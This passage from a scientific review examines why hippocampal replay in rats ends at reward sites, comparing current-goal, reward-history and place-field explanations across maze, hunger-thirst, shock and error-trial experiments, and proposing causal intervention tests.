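Jensen and colleagues compared the simulated paths with replay in Widloski and Foster's recordings from the maze with movable barriers. They selected forward replays that began at the rat's location while it waited at a well before its next trip. Before the rat returned to Home, more replays passed through Home than through the other available wells on average (p < 0.001). This result is weaker than the excess of replay endpoints that Widloski and Foster had found at Home.

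The rat's next move matched the first step of a replay 62 per cent of the time when the replay reached Home without crossing a barrier, and 40 per cent of the time otherwise. The network shows a similar difference because successful paths change its policy. In the rats, much of the difference could arise even if replay had no effect on behaviour, because a rat about to go Home will usually set off in the same direction as a replay that goes there. Jensen and colleagues acknowledge that the rat may already have been more likely to take that route before the replay.

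Jensen and colleagues looked at pauses with at least three replays. The share that reached Home, relative to other wells, increased from the first replay to the third (p = 0.009), even after they adjusted for time since arrival and time until departure. The rat received no new reward between these replays and its goal did not change, so neither a fixed preference for Home nor the goal alone explains the increase. In their network, each simulated path can improve the policy that generates the next one, and they propose that replay does the same in rats.

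Selection could produce a similar pattern. If every replay has a 30 per cent chance of reaching Home and the rat stops replaying as soon as one succeeds, then in any pause with three or more replays, the first two must have failed, while the third still has a 30 per cent chance of success. The success rate would appear to rise even though each replay's chance of success had not changed. Jensen and colleagues consider this explanation less likely because the rats had to wait 5 to 15 seconds for the next reward to become available, but they cannot exclude it.

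The reanalysis does not separate the current goal from reward history either, since both predict replay to Home. Before trips elsewhere, the analysed replays started with the rat at Home, so they could not show whether replay would still run to Home when the rat needed to go somewhere else.

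## Experiments that separate the present goal from past reward

Researchers have separated the current goal from past reward in four ways. They have moved the goal, changed what the animal wants, made a familiar place dangerous, and compared trials on which the animal chose correctly with trials on which it didn't. The possible explanations for why replay ends at reward sites predict different results in each case.

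| Cause | The goal moves | The rat stops wanting the reward | A known place becomes dangerous | The rat chooses wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowded fields, in the brain or only in the recording | Old goal, until the fields move | No change | No change, unless fields gather there | Same as before a correct choice |
| Worn paths | Old goal, until the links change | No change, until its habits change | Replay still runs there for a while | Same as before a correct choice |
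| Past reward | Old goal, until the new one has paid often enough | No change at first | No pull, unless bad outcomes count too | Same as before a correct choice |
| Goal signal | New goal, once the rat knows it | Whatever the rat wants instead | Somewhere else | The place it is wrongly heading for |

The predictions in the last column hold only if the rat has had the same experience before its right and wrong choices. This is often untrue, because rats make many of their errors early in learning, when they have found reward at the goal only a few times. The prediction for a goal signal also requires that the rat errs by aiming at the wrong place, but a distracted rat might have the right target and still take the wrong turn.

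### Eight arms and a goal that kept moving

Gillespie and colleagues built a maze about a metre square, with a central box and eight arms, and trained four rats on it for about three weeks before implanting electrodes. Each trial began at a port in the box, where the rat drank a little sweetened milk. One of two ports in the middle of the box, chosen at random, then lit up, and the rat had to hold its nose there for between 2 and 20 seconds. After a tone and another small drink, it could visit one arm. Only one arm, the goal, gave a reward, which was three times as large as the reward at a port in the box.

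The goal arm kept giving rewards until the rat had collected a set number, between 4 and 15. The goal then moved to another arm without any signal, and the rat found out when it went to the old arm and got nothing. In the search phase that followed, it generally tried a different arm on each trial until it found the new goal. In the repeat phase, it kept returning to that goal. A block consisted of one search phase and the repeat phase after it, and a session contained several blocks.

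In this design, every choice followed a wait in the same small box, so the starting location of the replays varied little while the goal changed. The open-field comparison between trips to HOME and trips elsewhere lacked this control.

The researchers decoded each ripple in steps of 2 milliseconds and assigned it to whichever part of the maze (the box or one of the arms) held most of the decoded probability. In each rat, 35 to 47 per cent of ripples represented a part of the maze that the rat was not in. Because a replay was assigned only to an arm, the results don't distinguish one that stopped halfway along the arm from one that reached the food port at its end.

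In the search phase, the rats replayed the previous goal more than any other single arm. The researchers analysed trials on which the arm just visited, the arm about to be visited and the previous goal were all different. Before the choice, the previous goal accounted for roughly 20 per cent of arm replays, compared with the 12.5 per cent expected if the rats replayed every arm equally often. The rats replayed the arm they had just visited less often than chance. Two of the four rats replayed the arm they were about to visit slightly more often than chance, but the other two did not.

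A rat that is still searching has no known goal to replay, so the repeat phase is the better test. The rats' choices showed that they remembered the new goal after a single reward there. Yet their replay still favoured the previous goal as strongly as before. The current goal arm, which they were about to visit, had only a small effect on replay, and that effect varied between rats.

To use all the trials, Gillespie and colleagues fitted a model of the form

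log(rate) = b₀ + b₁ × past + b₂ × future + b₃ × current + b₄ × previous

Here

- rate is the expected number of replays of an arm on a trial;
- past, future, current and previous each equal 1 if the arm is the one last visited, the one about to be visited, the current goal or the previous goal, and 0 otherwise;
- b₀ sets the baseline rate, and each other b measures the effect of one label.

The model adds effects on a logarithmic scale, so each label multiplies the rate by exp(b). This factor was about two for the previous goal and, in every rat, below one for the arm last visited.

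Rats did replay the current goal more often as they collected more rewards there. When the researchers split the repeat phase by the number of rewards collected at the new goal, they found a consistent increase only after five or more. The trend was reliable in all four rats but weak on any one trial, since the number of rewards explained 1 to 3 per cent of the variation in how often the rat replayed the goal.

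Within a few trials of the switch, the rats visited the old goal no more often than arms that had never been the goal, but replay of the old goal faded slowly. It peaked several trials after that arm was last rewarded and, in all four rats, stayed elevated through at least two more complete blocks, during which the rats found and learned two more goals.

This is the clearest evidence so far against a current-goal signal as the main influence on where replay goes. The goal (G) had changed and the rats' behaviour showed that they knew it, but replay still followed the reward history (H). Gillespie and colleagues suggest that planning may take place in theta sequences instead, which would fit the finding that theta sequences in the Honeycomb maze turned towards a new goal. They also doubt that these replays update values, as the gain-and-need account proposes, because the rats' choices changed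 much faster than their replay did.

### Was it the rewards or the runs?

The experiment separates reward history from the map (M) less well. In the repeat phase, a rat collected each reward by running to the goal arm, so rewards and runs increased together. Links that strengthened over ten runs and then weakened over the next two blocks would produce much the same rise and fall.

The researchers compared the decoded and true positions of rats running on the goal arm, and the error did not change systematically over a block. Repeated reward had therefore not altered the code for that arm enough to disturb decoding. But a few extra place fields could have accumulated near the food without making decoding less accurate.

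Among arms that had never been the goal that session, the rats replayed arms they had not visited for five trials more often than arms they had visited in the last one or two. This counts against the simplest worn-path account. If each run made an arm easier to replay for a while, the rats should have replayed the recently visited arms more often.

The suppression of recent arms also makes the weak result for the current goal harder to interpret. In the repeat phase, the current goal is usually the arm that the rat has just come from. If being the goal doubled an arm's replay rate and being the last arm visited halved it, the two effects would cancel, and the goal would be replayed as often as any other arm. The previous goal would not be suppressed, because the rat has not been there lately. The model can separate the two effects only by using the minority of trials on which the last arm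 was not the goal, such as those after an error. The data could therefore hide a moderate effect of the current goal, but that effect would not explain why the previous goal stayed so prominent.

### The dispute over the open field

Gillespie and colleagues interpret the open-field experiment differently. They think replay ran to HOME because the rat had found milk there many times, and that the rat's next destination had little effect on where replay went.

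In the 2022 reanalysis, Pfeiffer answered that replay never represented the previous RANDOM well significantly more than other wells, although the rat had just been rewarded there. Pfeiffer also found that HOME appeared in ripples within the first few trials, which is hard to reconcile with a slow build-up of past reward.

The observation about the RANDOM well is weak evidence because that well had usually given only one reward. In the eight-arm maze, replay of even the current goal increased reliably only after about five rewards, so we would not expect a single reward to have a visible effect.

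The timing of the smooth replays fits Gillespie and colleagues' account. HOME emerged in these replays around trials 7 and 8, after about seven drinks there. That is close to the count from the eight-arm maze, but the match is loose because the two laboratories measured different things.

The early ripples that jumped to HOME without a continuous path are hard to explain by the number of past rewards. They represented HOME after only a few drinks, and did so less later in the session, even though the number of rewards kept growing. Differences in method may not explain why the eight-arm study found no reliable early increase for the current goal. Its decoder accepts as continuous many events that older criteria would discard, so it probably included some ripples of this kind. A rule based on surprise would fit the rise and fall better, because milk at HOME is most surprising in the first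 few trials. Roscow and colleagues point out that most of the studies behind the view that reward biases replay did not separate reward from reward-prediction error.

The number of past rewards also doesn't easily explain why HOME was less prominent in replay before trips elsewhere than before trips home. The rats may have paused in different places before the two kinds of trip, but this finding is still the best open-field evidence that the next destination affects replay.

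Pfeiffer does not reject the eight-arm result, and concludes that the content of ripples may depend on what a task demands. That may be right, but almost any result would be compatible with it unless we know which demands should produce which content. A more direct test would be to move HOME halfway through an open-field session. If the rat soon ran straight to the new HOME while its replays kept ending at the old one for another 15 or 20 trials, reward history or a slow map would be responsible. If the replays switched after one or two drinks, neither a count of five rewards nor a slowly changing map could explain the switch.

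### Hungry rats and thirsty rats

Moving the goal always gives the animal new rewards in a new place. Carey and colleagues (2019) avoided this by changing what the rats wanted. Their T-shaped maze had food at the end of the left arm and water at the end of the right arm. The rats were hungry on some days and thirsty on others. They could choose either arm, and mostly went to the one with whatever they lacked.

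Replay shifted the other way, leaning more towards the water arm on hungry days and more towards the food arm on thirsty days. The shift was already present while the rats rested before the day's first run, and the day's experience did not reverse it. The study covered 19 sessions in four rats. In the rest before the task, 13 of the 15 changes between hunger and thirst moved replay in the opposite direction from behaviour.

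The controls for place fields are fairly strong. Carey and colleagues corrected for uneven coverage of the two arms by comparing each ripple's score with 1,000 scores calculated after randomly permuting the fields for left and right trials. During running, the decoder identified the water arm somewhat better than the food arm, but its accuracy did not differ between hungry and thirsty days. A fixed bias toward one arm could not have produced a shift that reversed between hungry and thirsty days.

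The evidence about paths is weaker. The main analysis decoded each ripple as a whole, ignoring the order of firing. When the researchers looked for sequences, the counts shifted in the same direction in each rat, but the shift was not statistically significant for forward sequences alone, reverse sequences alone, or the parts of sequences beyond the junction. The study therefore shows which side of the maze ripples represented, but provides little evidence about where the replayed paths ended.

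None of the simple accounts in the table predicts this result. If replay were drawn to the current goal, it would have favoured food when the rat was hungry. A preference for recent reward better explains replay during the rest before the task, because hunger and thirst alternated between sessions, so a hungry rat had mostly drunk water in the session before. But by the end of a hungry day, the rat had mostly eaten food, and replay still favoured water. The strength of the rat's preference in one session also failed to predict the replay bias before the next, although that bias was related to the rat's preference later the same day.

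Gillespie and colleagues think the result fits their account because the neglected arm had reliably given reward in the past and the rat had not visited it lately. That holds for replay during pauses late in a session, but not during the rest period before the session, when replay was biased away from the arm the rat had visited less and was about to prefer.

The result also reveals a problem with the definition of goal coding, which requires replay to depend on the goal but not to favor it. If hunger and thirst set the rat's goal, replay met this definition, because it depended on the goal while the maze stayed the same. A system could use a variable for the current goal to replay everything else, perhaps to preserve memories that the rat is not about to refresh. But this could not explain why replays end at the goal in other tasks.

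### Replay into a place the rat avoids

In the shock experiment by Wu, Haggerty and colleagues (2017), replays ran into the shock zone, which the rats then avoided. The zone was at the end of the dark half of the track, which the rats had at first strongly preferred to the light half.

A signal for where the rat wants to go cannot explain these endpoints. Gillespie and colleagues describe how replay could still serve planning, as a plan for what not to do. Pfeiffer similarly interprets replay to places of positive or negative importance as a sign that replay helps the animal evaluate its options. On this view, the endpoint is an option the animal is considering, and the decision to approach or avoid it happens later or elsewhere.

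A simpler explanation may be enough, because Diekmann and colleagues reproduced the effect with their model, which has no variable for a goal. They simulated a track of 20 places, with the shock zone in the last two, and let the agent run 30 laps before any shock. They weighted the stored experiences by the time that the real rats had spent in the dark and light halves. After one shock, the model generated replays that entered the shock zone because the agent had so much experience there, and these replays helped the agent learn to stay away. They did not try to match exactly where or how often the real replays occurred.

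Another explanation is that replay favours reward sites because they are strongly encoded. In CMR-replay, the memory model from *A unifying account of replay as context-driven memory reactivation*, reward and punishment both strengthen the link between a place and its context, so replay should favour shock zones as well as food wells. This fits the general pattern across experiments better than a rule based only on good outcomes, but it doesn't explain why a hungry rat would replay the water arm.

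Place fields are harder to control for here because the rats stayed out of the shock zone afterwards, so the fields that represent it must be estimated from earlier runs. If a cell that fired in the shock zone had since gained a field where the rat now paused, a decoder using the old fields would mistake the rat's present position for the shock zone. This error is less likely to produce a whole path into the zone than a single decoded position, because several cells would have to change in a matching order.

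Two other studies show how far the map can change after shock. In *Hippocampal place cell remapping occurs with memory storage of aversive experiences*, 14 rats learned to avoid a short route to food after a mild shock. Many place cells changed their fields, and the fields changed more when the rat remembered the shock than when a drug had impaired the memory. But the fields did not move towards or away from the shocked place, so crowding is an unlikely cause of replay into a shock zone. Ormond and colleagues also found that the map changed when rats learned to avoid certain arms. To deal with the decoding problem, they updated the place fields on every lap and decoded each replay with the fields from the lap on which it occurred. They could do this because they sometimes forced the rats to enter the arms where shocks were given.

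### What replay does when the rat gets it wrong

If past reward or the layout of the map determines where replay ends, endpoints should be the same before a correct choice and before an error. In *Hippocampal place cell sequences differ during correct and error trials*, Zheng, Hwaun and colleagues (2021) found that the endpoints differed.

Four rats ran laps in one direction around a circular track a metre across, starting and finishing at a rest box. Small markers stood every 10 centimetres, and in each session one of the ten markers furthest from the box was the reward site. On the first run of each trial, a yellow cue marked the site and the rat got food for stopping there. After 30 seconds in the box, the rat ran again without the cue and had to stop at the same place. It did this eight times. The most common error was stopping one marker too early or too late.

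From the fifth trial on, when performance had levelled off, replays in the rest box ended at the reward site more often than chance on correct trials. On error trials, they showed no significant preference for any location. To set the chance level, Zheng and colleagues rotated each decoded replay around the track by a random distance, 5,000 times, and recorded how much probability fell at each location in the last moment of the event. Replays did not start at the reward site more often than chance, and they showed no bias towards ending there before the rats had learned where the reward was.

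This experiment deals with crowding the most directly of those described here. More of the recorded cells were active at the reward site after learning than before, so the researchers randomly discarded some of them from the analysis until their number matched the rest of the track. They also gave every location the same prior probability. The extra cells were still in the brain on both correct and error trials, so crowding could help explain the bias on correct trials but not its absence on error trials.

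Frequent travel along the same route is also a poor explanation. Every lap continued past the reward site and back to the box, so a replay that followed the usual route would have passed through the site and ended beyond it.

Reward history is harder to exclude. By the fifth trial, a rat had eaten at the site between four and eight times, depending on how many tests it had passed, so the bias appeared after about as many rewards as had mattered in the eight-arm maze. A rat doing badly in a session would also have had fewer rewards and contributed more of the error trials. The most recent reward can't explain the difference between correct and error trials, though. The rat had just eaten at the marked site before the rest that preceded the test, whether or not it went on to make an error, and the bias was present on correct trials when the researchers considered only that rest.

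The results do not support a signal for the rat's own target either. If a rat stopped at the wrong marker because that marker was its target, replay should have ended there. Zheng and colleagues compared the end of each replay with the place where the rat stopped, using a correlation that is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for none. On error trials, the correlation was 0.07 in the first four trials, 0.04 in the next four and 0.02 in later tests. The replays may instead reflect how well the rat remembers the site. A clear memory could produce both a replay that ends there and a correct stop, and both could fail when the memory is vague.

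Even that explanation does not easily account for the four or six further tests that the rats ran five minutes after the eighth trial. They still performed well above chance, but their replays no longer ended preferentially at the reward site. The goal was still the same food location, and they had been rewarded there more times than before. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the memory may have moved to the cortex by then, or that the task had become too easy to need replay. Whichever is true, neither the current goal nor the reward history is enough to predict where replay ends.

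Gillespie and colleagues found no such difference in the eight-arm maze. Rats that knew the goal replayed it at least as often before choosing the wrong arm as before choosing the correct one. Two of the four rats replayed the arm they were about to choose more often before errors. The rats replayed every kind of arm more before errors, which suggests a general change in their state, such as uncertainty or distraction. Statistical models based on the number of replays of each kind of arm predicted errors at close to chance.

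The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because they measured different things. Zheng and colleagues examined the last decoded location in a task where most errors were off by 10 centimetres. Gillespie and colleagues counted which arms were replayed, so their method would miss a change in where along the arm replays ended. The stage of learning also differed. Zheng's rats had only eight trials to learn a new location in each session. Gillespie and colleagues make a similar point about a study by Xu and colleagues (2019), in which replay of the coming path was missing before errors. Those errors came mainly while the rats were learning the day's reward sites, before they had often been rewarded there.

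### What interventions can add

In all these experiments, the researchers either changed the task and observed replay or compared replay with what the rat did next. With either method, a third factor, such as memory or attention, could affect both replay and behaviour. Changing brain activity directly can remove some of that doubt, but only if the experimenter changes the right activity.

Most interventions so far have disrupted ripples, and Pfeiffer's 2018 review cites six studies in which this impaired memory. These studies test the effects of replay, not its causes. A rat without ripples might learn poorly because it can no longer plan a route to a target or, as Gillespie and colleagues note, because it failed to store an accurate memory of the maze that it would have used for planning at another time.

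Selective disruption is more informative. Zheng and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers decoded neural activity in real time and interrupted the reactivation of one environment. The results suggest that replay of specific content is necessary for remembering it later. Researchers could in principle interrupt only the replays heading for the goal. If the rat then took longer to get there, this would show that those replays matter for behaviour, but they might still have headed for the goal because of its past rewards.

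Finding out why a replay ends where it does requires changing something that comes before it. Among replay experiments, *Spatial localization of hippocampal replay requires dopamine signaling* comes closest to doing this. On new tracks, when the reward at one end increased, normal rats produced about six times as many reverse replays there. An earlier version of the study, which gives more detail, reports that when the rats' midbrain dopamine neurons were silenced, the rate at that end only doubled, and the rate at the unchanged end also rose somewhat, though not significantly. But dopamine carries information about reward, and the replays it affected started at the food instead of ending there.

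A stronger experiment would change a candidate goal signal while leaving the map and the reward history unchanged. No published study appears to have done this for replay in an animal. The one-sided inactivation that biased theta sequences changed a direction signal, not a remembered goal.

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush and colleagues (2025) ran a comparable experiment on a neural network trained to play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. They could read from the network's internal activity the routes along which it was going to move and push boxes. When they altered that activity to represent a different route, the network often followed it. The network's connections and the puzzle had not changed, so the altered activity must have been responsible. The experiment is an example of a causal test of a represented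 plan, although it altered a planned route rather than a destination alone and is not evidence about how the hippocampus works.

An equivalent experiment in rats could use the hypothetical task with a tone for well A and a buzzer for well B. Pfeiffer suggests the orbitofrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, as a likely place to look for a goal signal, because neurons there represent a distant goal before the animal sets off and while it travels. Experimenters could label the neurons active after the tone and stimulate them after the buzzer, while the rat waits at its usual spot. If replays then ended at A more often, before the rat had moved or received any new reward, this would indicate that the endpoint depends on a goal signal.

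The experimenters would also have to show that the place fields at both wells had stayed the same, and that stimulating an equal number of other neurons didn't have the same effect. They should also compare the replays with the rat's choice. If the replays went to A but the rat still ran to B, the stimulation might have called up a memory of A without changing what the rat was trying to reach.
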